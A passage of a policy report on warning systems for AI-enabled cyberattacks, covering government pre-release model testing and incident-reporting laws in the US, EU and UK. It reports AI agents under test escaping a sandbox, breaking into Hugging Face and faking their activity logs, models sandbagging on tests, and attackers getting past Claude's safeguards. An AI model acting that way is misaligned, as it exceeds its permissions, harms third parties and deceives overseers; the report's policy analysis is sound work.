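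The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. According to the order, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing.

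The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order sets no minimum gap between the two, so the defenders' head start can vary from one release to the next.

Compared with the 2024 proposal, the order is stronger on finding dangerous capabilities than on warning others about them. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order also creates a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. But section 3 does not require the NSA to tell a water company that a model capable of attacking it is about to be released.

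The government was already testing unreleased models before the order. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, which matters because a model that refuses to hack may appear unable to.

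Much less is known about testing under the order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the first eight weeks as informal, with no published criteria or timelines. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before its wider release. An export-control order made Anthropic's most capable models unavailable for 19 days. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) dates the controls, on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from 12 to 30 June. Export control is a separate power from the voluntary framework, but a developer that had just seen it used might not feel very free to refuse testing.

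The White House said in August that the framework was finished, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a report that the framework would apply only to the top models from US developers. If so, the government would need another way to learn about Chinese models, and the FBI found that the models behind ARTEX were mostly Chinese.

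Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The administration has since refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that sued for them, despite an agreement reached that month (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

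Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Semafor's columnist argues that the programme's real use is to give the government a head start, including on offensive capabilities that it would want to keep private anyway. That may be right, but it's a problem for anyone relying on the programme for warnings, because an agency that can use a capability in its own operations has a reason to keep quiet about it.

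The critics mostly want the government to publish the rules and keep the tests secret. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption strength and computing hardware but classified methods of assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert checks for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that the government publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would let a hospital or power company see whether it could qualify.

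Most organisations will never be trusted partners, so only public warnings reach them. The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued one on 22 June 2026 without naming a specific threat. A warning like that can help a security manager ask for money or bring forward an overdue upgrade, but it can't help them decide which system to fix first.

### How much time a warning gives

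A warning is useful to the extent that defenders can finish their work before attackers catch up. A simple calculation gives the usable margin, counting from the day a finder first sees the capability:

Usable margin = months until attackers have a comparable model − months to report, verify and patch

The numbers below are illustrative, since there are no good measurements for most of them. In the first row, attackers take 12 months to catch up, as in O'Brien and colleagues' imagined case. Reporting the capability takes two weeks and verifying it takes a month. Patching takes six months. Two of those are for writing the fixes, about what the PHP maintainers had, and four are for users to install them.

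| Situation | Attackers catch up | Report | Verify | Patch | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer needs a year | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | +4.5 |
| Rival developer needs six months | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Same, but defenders patch twice as fast | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | +1.5 |
| Attackers misuse the model itself once it is released | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | −6 |
| Thieves copy the model after two weeks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | −7 |

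Executive Order 14409 makes the fourth row the relevant one. Thirty days of government access followed by two weeks of restricted release, as with GPT-5.6, comes to about six weeks. After that, attackers don't need a comparable model because they can try to use the original. The developer's safeguards may hold them off for longer, but the attackers in the Claude Code campaign got around Claude's.

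Patching takes the most time in every row, so faster reporting alone can't make a negative margin positive. Cutting the reporting time from two weeks to a day would add less than half a month. Late discovery has a larger effect. If testers notice the capability three months after it first appeared, rivals have probably had those three months to catch up, and the margin in the first row shrinks from 4.5 months to 1.5.

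The margin also varies between defenders. A large cloud company might patch in days, while an organisation running an unsupported version of PHP can't patch at all. A warning can still help when the margin is negative, because the developer can delay the release or limit who gets the model, and defenders can disconnect the most exposed systems or watch them more closely.

### Missed capabilities, ignored alarms and informed attackers

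A warning before release depends on testers finding the capability. Several experts who spoke to O’Brien and colleagues doubted that existing tests would catch the risks that worried them. A model may also become more capable after release, when users connect it to better tools. Mehta cites research from 2024 showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. Testers can remove a model's safeguards so that it doesn't refuse their requests, but it may still underperform deliberately.

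I would therefore treat a test that finds a dangerous capability as strong evidence and one that finds none as weak evidence. Testing has to continue after release, and outside researchers need somewhere to report what they find. In the case of the PHP flaws, for example, a test of general hacking ability would not have shown the maintainers that a weakness they already knew about had become exploitable.

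Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies that fear punishment for staying silent to report almost anything. They cite the US hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem when they let the hacking test continue after the June alert. Clearer definitions would help, as would faster processing for reporters with a good record, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

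A higher reporting threshold makes it easier for a series of small improvements to add up to a dangerous capability without any one of them triggering a report. The Federation of American Scientists plan proposed starting with a "fire alarm" for large jumps and moving to continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of danger. In 2024 the plan found no immediate concern about the models of the day. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 have overturned that judgement and made the case for continuous monitoring much stronger.

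The remaining worry is that attackers can learn from a warning which kinds of system a model can break into, and so where to look, even if it contains no technical details. The 2024 proposal therefore calls for informing defenders in sequence and the public last. For the same reason, O'Brien and colleagues want the clearinghouse to collect only the minimum it needs to rank a report and pass it on. A database of dangerous capabilities would also be an obvious target for spies.

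Secrecy gets harder as more defenders are told, though, and protecting a whole industry means telling many people. Even the fairly small group that prepared the PHP fixes could not keep the details secret until the planned release. A government warning thousands of hospitals or water companies should probably assume that attackers will hear too, and have the patches ready before it sends the warning.

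## Warning from victims' reports and attack data

Pre-release tests miss some capabilities, and they don't cover models that criminals have altered on their own machines. The first sign of an attack with such a model often comes from a victim. The report comes too late to prevent that victim's break-in, but it can protect organisations the attackers haven't reached yet.

### From one report to a wider alert

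In the US, victims can report a cyber incident to CISA through an online portal. The first report often lacks detail because the victim is still trying to get the intruder out, so CISA also accepts updates. In its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, CISA expected about 26,000 initial reports a year and assumed that half of the victims reporting would send one update and a quarter would send a second.

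CISA's staff then decide which reports need attention first. Companies in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with industry, have a separate, voluntary route for reporting incidents that affect AI systems. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the stages these reports go through, including triage, analysis and publication.

Analysts also compare each report with others. For example, a hospital might find an intruder connecting from a particular server, and two days later a water company might report the same server address. Together, the reports suggest a campaign. CISA can send the address to other hospitals and water companies, which can block it and search their records for it. A shared technique, such as stealing passwords, is much weaker evidence because thousands of unrelated attackers use it.

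AI agents may make matching harder because they can write new code for each victim, leaving fewer identical files. But the attacker still has to run the agents from somewhere, and a server can reveal the attack, as one did in South Korea.

### The US reporting law that has yet to take effect

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CIRCIA became law in March 2022, but its requirements take effect only when CISA issues a rule to implement it. Under the proposed rule, operators of critical infrastructure would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimates that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors (Mondaq, 2026).

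CISA published the proposal in April 2024 but missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it, and then its own targets of May and September 2026. The agency blamed the volume of comments and said it wanted to streamline the rule, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and complained that it would add to the many reporting duties companies already had. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) also reports that the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee was pressing CISA to finish promptly.

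The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and, according to MeriTalk (2026), was still there on 11 November. The text is not public, so the scope and deadlines could differ from the proposal. In late November, National Law Review (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027.

Even then, CIRCIA will miss some useful warnings. A reportable incident must be substantial and must "actually jeopardize" a system or the information on it, so a company that blocked an intruder from getting in would not have to report the attempt. The early attempts that Amazon caught against the PHP flaws would probably be exempt for this reason. Widening the definition would have a drawback, because companies that commented on the proposal already feared that it would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting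 Requirements* (2026).

The proposal also exempts most small businesses, apart from certain categories such as hospitals and some defence contractors, even though AI agents let attackers attack small targets with little effort.

The 72-hour deadline is also slow compared with the attacks. An attacker who took three hours per victim, roughly the pace of some ARTEX intrusions, could break into 24 organisations one after another before the first victim's report was due, and an attacker running several agents at once could reach far more. Victims can report sooner, though, and one that reports in the first hour could still help most of the others.

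The reporting deadline does not start until a victim notices the incident. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes Zack Finstad of the security firm Logically as saying that some systems keep only 30 days of records, while a company may discover an incident after 60. When Anthropic told victims in July about intrusions that went back to April, an organisation with 30 days of logs would have had little left to check. The proposed rule would make companies keep records of reported incidents for two years, but it would not recover logs they had already deleted.

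### CISA's new form

While the rule is pending, CISA has improved its voluntary reporting. On 9 November 2026 it introduced a form on which victims indicate whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or an attempt to trick people. They describe the intruder's behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can compare reports more easily. CISA estimates that the form takes 30 minutes, including gathering the facts, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). It had estimated three hours for an earlier version.

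CISA's new voluntary incident reporting form doesn't appear to include a direct question about AI. None of the 22 questions in CISA's draft *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set* mentions AI. CISA could have added one that does before the launch, but press reports on the new form don't describe one.

A victim can still record the use of AI in the opening summary or the optional notes at the end. The victim can also use the ATT&CK terms, because MITRE ATT&CK lists AI among the capabilities that attackers acquire while preparing an attack. But in the draft, the category for such preparations appears only in the list for ordinary office networks. A water company reporting an attack on its pumps would choose from the list for industrial control systems, which has no such category.

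Few victims could confidently classify an attack as AI-enabled. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that much of attackers' AI activity happens where the target can't see it.

CISA could fix the gap with one question asking whether AI was involved (yes, suspected, no or undetermined) and what the evidence is. The draft already accepts "unknown at this time" for the flaws the attacker used. Asking for the evidence matters more than asking whether AI was involved, because a victim might answer "yes" after recovering a chat log or only because the attack seemed fast.

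### European deadlines

European law sets an earlier first deadline. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers mainly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 23 gives an organisation 24 hours from becoming aware of a significant incident to send an early warning, which mainly has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the organisation must add a first assessment of the damage and any technical traces it has found. A final report with the likely root cause is due within a month of the 72-hour notice.

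Splitting the report this way lets a victim raise the alarm before it understands what happened. The national response team should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, so reporting quickly may get the victim some help.

From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on makers of software and connected devices. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. For severe incidents that affect a product's security, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notice.

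The two laws complement each other. A hospital can report a break-in but may never learn which flaw the attacker used, while the product's maker can repair the flaw for every customer. Neither law requires a statement about AI, so one would most naturally appear in the final report, weeks after the first warning.

The UK's current rules give operators of essential services 72 hours to report an incident. The government introduced a stricter bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. It would also extend the rules to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the maximum fine for serious breaches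 at £17 million or 4% of global turnover.

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related incidents occur and stop them from happening again. The details will come in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry, so it is too early to know what companies would have to report. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was still before Parliament on 28 November.

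| Law | Who reports | First notice | Fuller report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure operators | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | Updates as facts emerge | Final rule not yet published |
| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report | In force, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and devices | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report | Reporting duties apply |
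| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Essential and digital services | 24 hours | 72 hours | Before Parliament |

All of these duties depend on somebody noticing the attack. The UK's voluntary Early Warning service can alert organisations to attacks they haven't noticed. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names with the National Cyber Security Centre for free. The centre compares them with attack data from public, commercial and confidential sources, and tells the organisation if there are signs of an intruder, suspicious traffic or an exposed weakness.

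The service suits small organisations that have nobody watching their networks, but they have to sign up and somebody has to read the messages. It also can't warn of an attack that has left no trace in the centre's data.

### Legal protection for sharing

A company may hesitate to share what it knows if the information could be used in a lawsuit. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tries to remove that fear by protecting the sharing of threat indicators, such as the address of an attacker's server, and defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks that server.

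A company can share these with the Department of Homeland Security, law enforcement or other companies without becoming liable for it. The act also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from public-records requests. In return, the company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* (2025) adds that the act expressly permits some network monitoring that might otherwise bring claims under wiretapping laws.

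The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, when its original ten years ran out, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The first renewal lasted until the end of January 2026, when the act lapsed again. On 3 February President Trump signed a retroactive renewal that ran to 30 September, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Another stopgap then extended the act to 11 December 2026.

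MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that in early December the bill was in trouble and Congress had yet to agree on the next funding measure. The act could therefore lapse for a third time within days.

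The damage from a lapse is hard to judge. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seemed to have a limited effect on sharing. But companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the act, and they might stop if it expired for good. Industry groups also argue that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the act's protection, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

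Congress wrote the act long before attackers used AI agents. A server address in an attacker's session with a model is probably a threat indicator, but it's less clear whether the rest of the conversation or the account holder's name is one. The House bill would add a definition of AI, but that alone wouldn't settle which of a developer's records the act protects.

### Recognising AI in a victim's logs

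Speed and volume are the obvious signs that an attacker used AI, but neither proves it. An ordinary script can try thousands of passwords a minute, and a large criminal gang can attack many companies at once. An attack that did use AI may also show neither sign. An operator can slow an agent down, and a person who used a model only to write a convincing email would leave no unusual traffic.

Quick adaptation is probably a better clue that AI is involved. If an intruder meets one unfamiliar obstacle after another and changes course within seconds each time, it is probably neither a simple script nor a person at a keyboard. But many victims don't keep logs detailed enough to show this.

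Authorities can usually send the first alert before establishing whether the attacker used AI. CISA found that AI agents relied on familiar techniques and flaws, so the immediate advice to other organisations would be much the same. Knowing that AI was used helps officials judge how quickly the attack might spread. They can also contact the AI's developer, which may hold a record of the attack and can close the account behind it.

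### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose CISA receives 10,000 reports and AI played a material part in 5% of them. An automated test that looks for signs of AI in the victims' logs catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable ones.

| | AI involved | No AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
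| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags, or about 30%, are correct, even though the test sounds fairly accurate. There are 19 times as many reports of incidents that didn't involve AI as of incidents that did, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

Catching more of the real cases would help little: even if the test found all 500, only about 34% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise that figure to 81%, with 400 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. An agency choosing between two tests should therefore first compare how often each wrongly flags an ordinary attack.

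A test this poor could still help measure the overall trend if its error rates are known. If AI had played no part in any of the 10,000 reports, the test would flag 1,000 of them. Each real AI case adds 0.7 of a flag on average, because the test flags 80% of AI cases and 10% of other reports. Dividing the 350 extra flags by 0.7 gives the correct number of AI cases, 500.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the agency assumed a rate of 12%, it would estimate only about 220 cases from the same 1,350 flags. Ordinary attack tools get faster every year, which would raise the false-alarm rate and could look like a rise in AI use.

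To judge a single report, investigators need evidence from outside the victim's network. The attacker's own tool or server is the best source, but investigators can't count on obtaining either. Developers' account records are the next best source. They could show that a customer was asking a model about the victim's systems at the time of the break-in, or connected from the same server as the intruder.

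Suppose developers check all 1,350 flagged reports against their records. They find a match for 60% of the real AI cases and, by coincidence, for 1% of the others. That produces 240 correct matches and about 10 wrong ones, so 96% of the matches are right.

The other 1,100 flagged reports have no match, but 160 of them, or about one in seven, still involve AI. Those attackers may have used an open-weight model or one from a developer that doesn't cooperate. So an agency could treat a match as strong evidence of AI use, but it would have to record reports without a match as undetermined.

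CISA could send AI developers the time of a break-in and the intruder's server address, and ask only whether any account matches. Developers would not have to hand over their customers' conversations.

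## Incident reports from AI developers

A developer that answers CISA's questions can help only with attacks that a victim has already noticed. When only the developer's staff have noticed a break-in, officials depend on the developer to report it. A California law in force in 2026 required developers to report some incidents, but according to state officials it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The reason is how the law defines an incident.

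### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a very capable model that needed less computing power falls outside it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (its parameters) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
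- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

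Late amendments narrowed the definition by limiting some categories to actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law's whistleblower section has a slightly wider definition, which also counts unauthorised access to model weights that leads to property damage.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must include the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The developer can amend the report later.

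Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For these developers, the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same computing and revenue thresholds and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), that period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying a formal decision. Developers report to a new state office known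 as DIGIT, which opened its portal on 10 November 2026.

The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a wider trigger, which included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Hochul had already agreed on changes with legislators, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the final version brought some key definitions into line with California's. New York will therefore probably require reports of much the same events as California, but with a much shorter deadline.

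The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

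A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A developer has two days if its model has disrupted critical infrastructure and five for a serious cyber security breach. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report them.

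| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some deception by models | Close to California's | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| First report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office |
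| Confidentiality | Closed to public-records requests; anonymised annual summary | Secure portal; public annual summary | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

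### Proposals in Congress

The US has no comparable federal law. In November 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of one, the SAFE AI Act. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that it would make developers publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose their autonomous research and development practices. Developers would also have to set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers on safety and security, and would face civil penalties for violations. Johnson's summary does not define an incident or give a deadline for reporting one, and those two details would largely determine what officials hear about.

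Two earlier bills are more specific. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would give developers seven days to report dangerous events to the Commerce Department. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts by a model to evade human oversight, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have to report these events even if no one had been hurt. Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents.

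The FRONTIER Act would give AI developers 72 hours to report incidents, and three of its four reporting triggers don't require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Rep. Trahan's office states in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that the reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting. New York's 72-hour deadline could then disappear soon after taking effect, which makes the federal definition and deadline important.

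### Reporting a broken claim

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes a quite different trigger in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. A broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, rests on narrower ones. One might be that the model can't help a technically able person with no security training to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Each narrower claim rests on evidence, such as a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it.

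An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer must report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, by emergency phone line or short form.

Ortega drew on nuclear power, aviation and biological research for the idea of reporting failures before they cause harm. In 2024, for example, a US nuclear plant had to report that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours. The facility matters only if the reactor core melts down, and there was no sign of a meltdown.

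He illustrates the scheme with an imaginary attack on the electricity grid. The developer admits in its case that its model could help with a cyberattack but claims that the safeguards will stop anyone from using it that way. Staff then discover that a customer has used the model to prepare sophisticated phishing messages aimed at the grid's employees. Because the safeguards have failed, the claim is weaker and the event counts as an incident, without anyone first having to estimate the chance of a blackout.

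Six hours after the discovery, the developer phones the agency to describe the attack, explain how it has blocked the attacker's access and share what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans. The agency warns the grid operator, confirms that the attack hasn't happened yet, helps protect the employees and gives the attacker's details to law enforcement.

Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, the agency investigates how the safeguards failed, using the attacker's full exchanges with the model. It then orders this developer, and any others that overlooked phishing, to cover it in their cases. Developers must also test future models against similar ways around the safeguards before release.

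SB 53 would not require a report when the developer makes its call, because nobody has been hurt. It might not require one even if the attack succeeded and caused more than $1 billion in damage. The law's cyberattack category covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here a person was directing the model.

Ortega also compares his trigger with the definition of a "serious AI hazard" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. That definition covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, so it also applies before any harm occurs. But if a developer's on-call staff learn that someone will use its model to help flood a water plant's systems with traffic, they may have no idea whether that could plausibly endanger anyone. With a national security case, the developer does most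 of this thinking beforehand, when it can consult experts.

The scheme gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, and whether the scheme would apply to open-weight models.

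Repeated incidents might also go unreported. After the grid attack, the developer might rewrite its claim to say that the safeguards stop most attackers. A second attack of the same kind would barely weaken the new claim, so the developer might not have to report it. To prevent this, an agency could require the developer to report every recurrence until it fixes the fault.

### Three cases, seven definitions

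The grid below applies each definition to three cases: the Claude Code campaign, in which customers misused a model; the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test; and a hypothetical near miss, in which an agent tries to escape its sandbox and fails.

| Definition | Misuse by a customer | Break-in by agents under test | Near miss in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No, according to the state | Only with deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk |
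| RAISE Act, final version | Probably not | Probably not | Probably as under SB 53 |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 version | If it raised the risk of critical harm | Probably | Possibly |
| EU AI Act and code | If the harm was serious | Unclear | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | If it revealed a dangerous capability | Probably | Probably |
| OECD serious hazard | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| National security case | Yes, if the case claimed the safeguards would hold | Only if the scheme covered tests | Only if the scheme covered tests, and then it depends on the claim |

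Most of California's answers follow from the word "injury." Nobody is known to have been physically hurt in either of the real cases. More strangely, the word also means that if spies copied a developer's most capable model, the theft would not be reportable until someone was hurt. By then, the spies might have had the model for months.

California's AI law excludes evaluations only from its deception category, and only if they are designed to make a model deceive its developer. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, measured hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, which, like other early coverage, overstates the exclusion.

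Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. One could reasonably argue that the deception category therefore applied, unless the episode failed to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 doesn't explain how to measure such an increase, so a developer that would rather not report can easily decide there wasn't one.

The EU answer is also unclear, because the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market but covers tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol alongside a more capable, unreleased model, and the test was supposed to stay in a sandbox. Officials would also have to decide whether taking a company's private code counts as serious harm to property.

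The near miss, a failed attempt by a model to escape its sandbox, could count for or against a national security case, depending on how the developer phrased its claim. It weakens a claim that the model won't try to escape, but supports a claim that the sandbox will hold. An agency reviewing such cases should probably require developers to make both claims, since escape attempts are worth knowing about even when the sandbox holds.

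OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. A reporting duty with the same wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring an injury, but it would not cover misuse by customers.

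### The first year of SB 53

The public doesn't yet know how many reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to a list of official reports in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cyber security incident at an AI company reportable. Mission Local found that the law did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed either.

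Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If officials received no reports, they could not tell from that alone whether developers had nothing to report or were ignoring the law.

The 15-day deadline would have been short enough to help in the OpenAI case if the trigger had been wider. By 26 May, a team at OpenAI had seen that agents had internet access they weren't allowed to have. If that had been reportable, the report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. New York's deadline would have moved the due date up to 29 May. The extra 12 days might have been useful, but a shorter deadline alone would not have required OpenAI to report the access.

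An official who received the report might have done no more than OpenAI's staff did. In *Trust but Verify*, a study by the Carnegie Endowment think tank of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices facing California. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

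### Too few reports, too many, and who may read them

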